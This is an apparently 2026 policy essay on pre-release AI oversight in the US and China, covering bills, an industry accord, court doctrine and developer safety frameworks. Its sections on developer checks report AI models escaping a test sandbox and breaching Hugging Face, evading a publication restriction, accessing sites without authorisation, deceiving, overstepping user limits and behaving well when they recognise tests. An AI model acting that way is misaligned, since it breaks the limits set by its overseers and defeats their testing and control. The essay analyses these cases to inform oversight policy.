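By December, Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). That month, the force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The companies must also form internal safety teams by that date, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026).

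The auditors will therefore start a month before those standards exist. The European Union did the reverse when it postponed its high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. Starting early lets auditors learn how each company works before they have to judge it. But in the first month each company can largely choose what its auditor looks for.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and missing a deadline breaks no law. A company could face a claim under consumer law for falsely advertising an audit, but not for openly refusing one. An auditor who finds a serious fault can tell the company and its board, but the accord gives nobody legal power to stop a release.

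The accord is phased oversight with voluntary promises as the first phase. It mentions future "laws or regulations", but Basu calls the reference vague, and the accord sets no date for them and no test of whether the promises have worked. The participants already disagree about whether a second phase is needed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, the Trump adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and, according to Basu, treated the matter as settled.

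### Competition with China and the fear of stifling industry

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration prefers to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, an approach Vance praised on the day of the accord. Trump promised the same day not to "stifle" a technology he thinks will eclipse the Industrial Revolution.

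Competition with China drives this preference. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump described "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative. If leadership in AI decides which country is most powerful, a rule that slows American companies is dangerous, and a promise those companies can revise as they go seems safer than a law that Congress might take years to correct.

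The argument is stronger against some rules than others. A country's lead depends mainly on how fast its companies develop new models, and a company can train its next model while the government tests the last one. A 45-day wait before public release therefore shortens the lead by much less than 45 days, though the company loses some revenue and gets user feedback later. The wait may even protect the lead slightly, since foreign rivals can't train their own models on the outputs of a model they can't use. A check before *internal* deployment shortens the lead more, because developers use their newest models to do research. If the lead is only a few months, as Bostrom estimated, repeated delays of that kind could eliminate it.

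China can also be a reason to regulate. *Newsweek* reported that competition with China was producing unusually broad agreement in Congress about AI legislation, according to the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026). In July Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill that combines mandatory testing with protection against foreign theft of American models. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026) quotes him as saying that the country "doesn’t have to choose between leading in AI" and having rules. People who worry about Chinese spying have reason to support inspections of American laboratories, whatever they think of the risk from AI itself.

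Critics of the accord mostly object that it relies on companies to police themselves. A *Newsweek* commentary said morality was perhaps the last word one would associate with corporate boardrooms. Their case gained support on the day of the signing, when *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu notes. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued that Congress had already made this mistake with social media, where inaction left companies to regulate themselves (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

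Schiff welcomes the largest companies' calls for regulation and likes the idea of independent monitors inside them, but he also says that only a law can require monitors at every company. A careful company could accept this argument, because under a voluntary scheme it may lose customers if it holds back a model over its auditor's concerns and a competitor ignores its own auditor. Competition gives every signatory a reason to do less than it promised, even if it meant the promise.

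A less flattering possible explanation for the administration's restraint is political donations. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee. The donation is weak evidence of influence, because OpenAI had supported the May draft of the executive order while other companies' leaders opposed it. Trump had also championed American dominance in AI from the start of his term.

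### Four kinds of gate

The bills in Congress differ widely in how much power they would give the government. Suppose government testers find that a finished model can break into a water company's control systems, and the developer wants to release it anyway. The table shows what would happen under each bill, and what would happen if the agency were too overworked to ever reach a decision.

| Bill | The testers find the danger | The agency never decides |
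|---|---|---|
| Warner's proposal: access for testing | Officials can warn the developer, which may release the model after 45 days | Release |
| Hawley and Blumenthal: compulsory evaluation | The developer gets a report and may release the model | Probably release, if the developer has cooperated |
| Revised FRONTIER Act: power to block | The government may block release | Release |
| SAFE AI Act draft: safety standards and power to block | The Commerce Secretary may block release | Probably release, if the model meets the standards |
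| MONITOR Act: licence | The regulator can refuse approval | No release |

In September Warner asked the Senate to approve a bill requiring developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for testing 45 days before release. The executive order invites developers to provide up to 30 days of access, so the larger change was that Warner's bill would have made access compulsory. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected on 29 September, the day of the accord. His objection alone was enough to stop the bill because Warner was trying to pass it without a formal vote. Warner has promised to keep trying, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

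His July bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would create a "mandatory secure testing environment" for the most advanced models before deployment. It leaves safety incident reporting voluntary, following the example of aviation.

The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It covers any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers of these systems must take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody may deploy a covered system until these duties are met, and violations carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

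The bill requires developers to take the test but not to pass it. The department must give each developer a formal report of the risks it found, with recommended safeguards, but the bill doesn't let it forbid deployment because of a bad report. The bill also doesn't specify how long testing may take or what counts as having "participated". If the tests must be finished first, a slow department could delay a model indefinitely, but if handing over the files is enough, the developer doesn't have to wait.

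The bill's definition of deployment also leaves a gap because it covers only access "outside the custody of the developer". A company could use an untested model internally indefinitely without violating the ban, though it would have to provide materials if the department asked. The computing-power threshold would exempt a more efficient model that fell slightly below it, even if that model were just as dangerous. The department could change the definition only if Congress passed a resolution approving the change.

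Hawley and Blumenthal designed the programme as the first step towards a permanent system. It would have to start within 90 days of the law's enactment. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to use the test results to recommend standards and licensing requirements to Congress. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Carpenter and Ezell suggested a similar approach for AI, in which a regulator collects evidence before it gets a veto. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee and has not passed it. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

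The FRONTIER Act began in the House as H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*), sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three newest bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Without standards, the regulator can respond to a danger nobody foresaw, but a developer can't tell in advance what would get its model blocked, a problem Anthropic had when the government restricted Fable 5.

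The SAFE AI Act would give the government a larger role. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the bill on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies would face civil penalties, and developers would be liable if their models harmed third parties by doing something unintended.

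The draft's most unusual provisions let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require meaningful human oversight of development. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research with these powers. The bill therefore covers some harms that a check at release would miss, such as the escape of OpenAI's models during an internal evaluation in July.

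But most of the draft's duties would begin only 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it on 1 February 2027, they would start on 1 August 2028. The Secretary's power to issue emergency orders stopping a model would begin almost immediately. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says these orders are for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Until the other duties began, the government would have to notice such a danger without the evaluators who are supposed to find it. The new office needs time to hire people and write standards, as the EU's experience shows, but Congress could at least require companies to share their own test results from the start.

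Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. As in the FRONTIER Act, independent organisations would do the testing under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Their description roughly fits what happened to GPT-5.6, but the executive order lets developers refuse review, which MONITOR would not allow.

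Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest of these three bills overall. But MONITOR has the stronger control at release, because a model stays off the market until somebody approves it. That default is safer for published weights, since a mistaken release is permanent. SAFE covers internal use and the pace of development, and government staff would do the testing. It offers more protection against a model that escapes from its developer's own computers, provided that SAFE's evaluators are already at work.

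### Bills outside this ranking

A bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would apply only after a model was in use. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This would give officials a proper legal basis for a withdrawal like that of Fable 5, but it would do nothing about published weights. The Sanders–Casar bill goes furthest toward oversight before deployment. It would permanently ban superintelligence and have a Cabinet-level department enforce the ban, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

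Senate negotiators also had a draft in September that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, created a power to block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear by the end of the month whether the negotiators could introduce anything before the election. None of the three newest bills overrides stronger state laws. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling". States could therefore add their own checks, although companies might then face several sets of rules.

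Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which *Politico* published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argues that the draft could make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. A weak law can do this if its narrow powers replace the broad ones that officials have been improvising. This risk matters for a gradual approach, because a modest first law helps only if it leaves room for later ones.

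### Whether courts would uphold a licence

Castro's complaint that licensing a model resembles licensing a publication is also a legal argument. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before speaking. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court allowed such a scheme only if the censor had to prove that the film was unprotected, any ban imposed before a court ruling was brief, and the court decided promptly.

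A licence on the drug model does nearly the opposite, since the developer bears the burden of proof and can't release the model if the regulator doesn't answer. If releasing a model counts as speech, a licence like MONITOR's will be the hardest kind of pre-release check to defend. A power to block releases is easier to defend if the government must quickly justify each use of it to a judge.

American courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech and that requiring an export licence for it was unconstitutional, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program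 did. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a chatbot's output is speech.

*Corley* suggests that Congress should base a licence on what models can do. That reasoning fits a rule about breaking into computers well, but it fits a rule about explaining how to make a pathogen less well, because an explanation is speech. Publishing weights also resembles publishing a book more than running a paid service does, so the constitutional objection is strongest when a developer publishes weights, which is the only kind of release that cannot be reversed.

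Judges may accept more restrictions on speech when national security is at stake. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing the sale of the video app TikTok affected free speech but upheld it, citing the risk that China would collect Americans' data. However, that law named a foreign adversary, while an AI licence would apply mainly to American companies.

Legal limits on agency power are a smaller problem for a well-drafted statute. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political importance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Both rulings threaten the use of export law to control chatbots more than they threaten a bill that grants the power explicitly. SAFE's limits on the growth of capabilities are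 more open to challenge, because Congress must give an agency some principle to follow when delegating a choice that broad. The Supreme Court applies that test leniently, as it did in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

Collecting fines may also take longer than sponsors expect. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant has a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. If judges apply the same reasoning to AI fines, the regulator will have to sue companies in court instead of fining them itself.

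### What pollsters have asked

Opinion polls show general support for stricter oversight, but little about which of these gates the public wants. A nationwide Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September 2026 found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. Someone could give both answers and still oppose a licence, perhaps because they distrusted the officials who would issue it.

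Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey came closer, since respondents could choose to allow superhuman AI only after proof of safety. But that question concerned development, and it left out who would confirm safety and how long people might wait for a useful product. A better question for Congress would describe a specific check, such as a 45-day review or a licence that an agency can refuse, and mention its drawbacks.

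### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They will chair the committees, including the Senate Commerce Committee, which received the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and decide which bills get hearings and votes. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But it found that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the result gives no clear mandate for any particular pre-deployment requirement.

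Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Schiff's bill will be a month old by then. The deadline affects SAFE less because its sponsors are still collecting comments on a draft.

The new majority will also face most of the old obstacles. One senator can still block an attempt to pass a bill without a vote, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Trump can veto a licensing bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. Maloy's support for SAFE therefore matters, although she is so far its only Republican sponsor. Trump also keeps control of the accord and can extend or drop its deadlines without asking Congress.

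## Checks that developers apply before release, and harm that comes earlier

Congress has not required any check before release, so frontier model developers mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough. They follow written safety frameworks, and in September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model because it did badly in internal tests. But several of the year's incidents involved models that OpenAI was still training or testing, so a check at release would have come too late to prevent them.

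### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of capability triggers that a company imposes on itself. The company picks a dangerous ability, such as carrying out cyberattacks, decides in advance what level of it would require extra protection, and then tests its models. If a model reaches that threshold, the company must add safeguards, restrict access or stop. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, an early UK government guide, advised developers to set such thresholds beforehand and to be ready to pause if the safeguards were not in place. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed a commitment to halt development in those circumstances as one of the features they share.

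OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. Astra was the first model rated Critical. OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks, and confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

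This oversight comes before deployment, but the developer judges its own models. OpenAI writes the thresholds, runs the tests and decides when it has reduced a risk "sufficiently". An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's corporate structure.

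### Two models withheld from the public

When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, it gave selected partners access for defensive security work, so that defenders could repair flaws before attackers had an equally good tool for finding them. OpenAI makes the same argument in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, where it calls this head start a "defender's window" and expects it to be brief.

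A restricted release also tests the model. Security experts look harder for faults than ordinary users do, as Amazon did with Fable 5, but they are less likely to find out how a lonely teenager or a careless office worker will use it. Organisations outside the chosen group, some of which have the weakest defences, wait longest for access. The advantage of restricting access ends when another developer releases a comparable model.

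OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within authorised limits and the other on reporting what it had done.

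OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for what a model can do, but GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on how it tended to behave. Behaviour matters just as much, since a capable model that respects its limits may be safer than a weaker one that ignores them. A standard for behaviour is harder to set in advance, because every model oversteps occasionally and somebody has to decide how often is too often. The same trait can also be useful. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Jain described the model as more persistent in completing tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

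OpenAI gave up a product launch by making this decision, which is good evidence that a developer will sometimes decline to release its own model. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it. OpenAI also confirmed the decision the day before technology executives met Trump at the White House, when showing restraint was useful.

### OpenAI's reviews before staff use and before release

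On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. The table draws on a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Alignment here means making a model behave as its developers intend.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
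|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | Alignment, filters against dangerous requests, monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, filters, investigation of misuse |

During research, OpenAI relies on isolation because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. In the middle stage, the model leaves isolation and can reach the internet, staff messages and the company's source code. OpenAI considers this a large change in risk, even though few people are using the model. For an AI agent, the size of Wildavsky's "small doses" depends at least as much on what the agent can reach as on how many people use it. An agent with access to the code that runs the company could do more damage than the same model answering a million homework questions.

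Staff use reveals ordinary faults, and OpenAI reviews the alerts from that period before a public release. Employees are not trying to make the model do harm, so their use reveals little about deliberate misuse. OpenAI therefore also runs automated attacks on its models before release and has outsiders test the most capable ones. After release, it looks for patterns of misuse across accounts. It also restricts some abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences to experts it has vetted.

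Under these rules a model does not advance unless it passes the review. As in drug approval, the burden of proof is on the people who want it to advance. But those people and the reviewers work for the same company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess the company's models and safeguards from inside. They may notice what OpenAI's own staff miss or would rather not see, though OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

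### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic applied a check even earlier, before pretraining, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him giving the main reasons as better security for the model's weights and better alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

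The AI Futures Project expects much less from the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thinks this slightly too low. The effect of a six-week delay is this small because Anthropic's other research continues. Researchers can keep improving their methods while the big training run waits, and the run benefits from those improvements when it starts.

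That estimate measures only lost time, so it is a fair criticism of the delay as a way to slow AI down but a poor measure of its value as a security precaution. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, people are safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day.

Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build better ones. Lifland estimates that this rule, if the company kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law to set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which Lifland's model suggests would postpone the two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These figures are medians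 with wide uncertainty, and they compare a single delay with a rule that applies repeatedly. Still, the rule plausibly has more effect than a check at public release, because developers use their newest models to build the next ones, and the rule slows that cycle each time while a check at public release does not.

Lifland thinks even the longer wait is too short. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a pause in AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

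### Incidents during training and internal use

In July 2026, models escaped from OpenAI's test environment during a test of their cyberattack skills, with some safeguards lowered to show their full ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. According to 日本時事新聞, the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so even a strict check at release would never have examined it. OpenAI's rule about safeguards during development did not cover it either, because the rule applies only to models rated Critical, and the company first gave a model that rating in September.

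OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different model, which can work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. In one evaluation, it had conflicting instructions about where to post a result, and it got around a restriction to publish the result outside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post but could not undo the leak, which was harmless and perhaps even useful. Other people had already seen the method, and six later record entries in the same public contest cite it.

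In September OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. At least one of these agents was still in training. On 20 September another agent in training got limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the work. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

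These cases come from OpenAI, which looks for such incidents and publishes many of them. They do not show that OpenAI is more careless than its competitors, or how much of the harm from AI occurs before release. Members of the public mostly cannot use a model for fraud or hacking until they have access to it. But a model that no customer could use broke into Hugging Face, an outside company, and this one case shows that a model can harm the public before its developer releases it.

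Companies' legal duties still apply mainly to released models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and EU rules, covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model evades oversight.

### Whether oversight should begin with training

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that governments should decide which systems are too dangerous to build and require guarantees before development starts. One reason it gives, which Carpenter and Ezell also gave, is that someone could steal or leak a model that its developer had decided not to release. Meta's LLaMA model became public in a way the company had not intended. The think tank also expects some future systems to keep learning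 after deployment, which would leave no finished product to test.

OpenAI gives more practical reasons for strict controls on research. Models still in research have not completed the safety training and reviews that come before release. Researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than customers do, and in one case set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem. Training also involves a huge number of actions that no person looks at individually. So the models with the fewest safeguards may be working in the largest groups, with little direct supervision.

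Both companies now accept some form of check before or during training. Amodei would require a risk assessment each time a company begins to train a frontier model or to use it internally, and would let the government block either. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. Ideally the documentation would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

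One objection is that such rules would burden ordinary research, and OpenAI's experience supports it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the controls the company introduced after the July breach. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use, so a team with a fixed computing budget could do about a sixth less of this work. Safety researchers need the same models and secure systems, so they also had to wait, even though OpenAI moved their work to the new systems first.

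The burden depends on which models the rules cover. OpenAI applies its strictest controls to Astra and to work related to cyberattacks. It requires the new monitoring for training and tests with tools only if a model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A law with a similar threshold would exempt a university group training a small model. The objection is strong against requiring a licence for every training run, but much weaker against checks on the few companies at the frontier.

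Deciding what to check is harder, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. An inspector can, however, examine how well a laboratory protects the weights, whether its isolation holds, and who can stop a run. A careful developer could pass such an inspection, which demands much less than proof that a future model will be safe. Biologists accepted a similar arrangement when they resumed recombinant DNA research under tighter laboratory rules.

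The inspector would have to test the staff as well as the equipment. OpenAI says it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but the incident of 20 September suggests that deciding to give that order may take much longer. Under the procedure OpenAI published in August, its teams should respond to the most serious alerts by pausing the activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If the September alert was in that category, the staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

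In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would therefore rely on loose judgement under heavy commercial pressure, and dangerous work might continue with "a stamp of approval". Westover also compares waiting for a failed safety case to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought.

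Lifland, a colleague of Westover's, agrees that such judgements will be contested but still wants the government to be able to block training and internal use, because the alternative is to trust each company to weigh public safety against its own interests. The two positions are compatible, because a power to stop projects is useful when the danger is clear, even if officials cannot certify that any project is safe.

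### How well tests predict behaviour in use

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues noted that models increasingly recognise tests and warned that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. OpenAI's later experience with its long-running model supports this warning, and the company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do.

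Tests are still worth having, since they caught the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers can also improve them with experience. OpenAI wrote new tests based on the long-running model's actual failures, and found that a model that did better on them also behaved more safely in use. When OpenAI repeated a set of earlier tasks with new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. But the set was small, and a model does not always misbehave the same way twice. Tests built from past failures also reveal little about kinds of failure that nobody has seen.

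Weak tests are a problem for requiring oversight before deployment, because a dangerous model can pass them. OpenAI concludes, as supporters of phased oversight usually do, that developers should begin with limited, monitored use and expand from there. For example, its staff noticed the faults in its long-running model, paused access and restored it with better safeguards. However, limited use is also a test that a dangerous model can pass. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may also behave well while it has only a few users, all of them monitored.

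Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and that tests catch 60 of them. Among the models that pass, about 4% are dangerous. If a limited release then exposes half of the remaining 40, the share falls to about 2%. But if those 40 passed because they behave well under observation, a limited release may expose none of them, in which case the share stays at about 4% and the developer expands access with more confidence.

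Two checks protect people better than one only if they tend to fail for different reasons. Developers therefore have reason to combine tests with measures that do not depend on a model's good behaviour, such as limits on what it can access and a way to switch it off, although the July breach got past measures of this kind. Withholding a model when its tests are doubtful, as an advocate of oversight before deployment might recommend, would not prevent all harm, because the developer still has the model. The model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released.

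## China's registration of AI services before launch

China, unlike the United States, requires companies to test a chatbot against an official list of risks and file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before offering it to the public. But the government has regulated AI one technology at a time and still has no general AI law.

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the main rules in July 2023, and they took effect that August. The rules, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" needs a security assessment and a filing. The Measures do not define that phrase, but a general-purpose chatbot open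 to the public almost certainly qualifies. In practice the filing must come before launch, although the Measures do not state this. Regulators call the number they give a registered application its "launch number".

### One chatbot, from training data to launch

Suppose a company in Beijing has trained its own model and wants to launch a text chatbot called Lantern (the company is invented). The pass marks come from a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but its drafters wrote it to support the filing process. The company goes through six steps:

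1. Before collecting text from a website, it checks a random sample. If more than 5% is illegal or "unhealthy", it may not use the site, so a forum where 60 of 1,000 sampled posts fail is out. It samples each source again after collection.
2. It filters all the remaining text, then has people read at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be clean. It also runs software over at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98%.
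3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering the 31 risks on the standard's list. At least 90% of the answers it samples must contain none of them.
4. It writes at least 500 questions that Lantern should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so Lantern cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics.
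5. It files the service through the local branch of the CAC. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months, partly by guiding companies one to one, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).
6. After launch, it displays the model's name and filing number where users can see them.

If the company had built Lantern on another developer's filed model, it would only have had to register with the local branch. This spares small firms most of the work, but an application built on a filed model can go wrong in ways that tests of the model did not reveal.

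The company must also keep testing after launch. It has to correct illegal content and report it to the authorities, update its test questions every month, and reassess the model after an important update. To address Carpenter and Ezell's worry about products that keep changing, China relies on the company to run the repeat tests and judge the results itself.

China's registration resembles a licence more than the European Union's self-assessment does, although Chinese law calls it a filing rather than a permit. The company produces the evidence, and officials can require it to explain its training data and algorithms and can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The Measures set no deadline for officials and do not provide for approval by default, so a company whose filing stalls has to wait, as American drug companies have had to since 1962.

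国家网信办's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports that companies had filed 1,245 services and registered another 955 applications that use filed models by 31 October 2026. Foreign companies have to file too. Apple completed a filing for its AI features on tablets and laptops in November, according to a headline published alongside 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

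### What the tests look for

Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as infringing copyright, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

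The list covers only faults in what a model writes. It has no separate test of whether a model can break into computers, give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon or evade its developer's control. Instructions for a weapon could count as prohibited content, so the tests might reveal some dangerous abilities by accident. They would be less likely to detect an AI agent that writes harmless sentences while doing something it should not.

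The 90% pass mark is also an average over all the risks, so it is better at catching common, minor faults than rare, serious ones. Only 20 of the 2,000 questions have to concern danger to people's physical or mental health, and the refusal questions need not cover that risk. If the sampled answers cover the risks in the same proportions as the question bank, a chatbot that gave dangerous advice on every health question could still score 99% by getting everything else right.

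The filing requirement depends on a service's influence on the public, so a developer must file for a mediocre public chatbot but not for a far more capable model that only the developer uses. The Measures exempt companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. This exemption would also have covered the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

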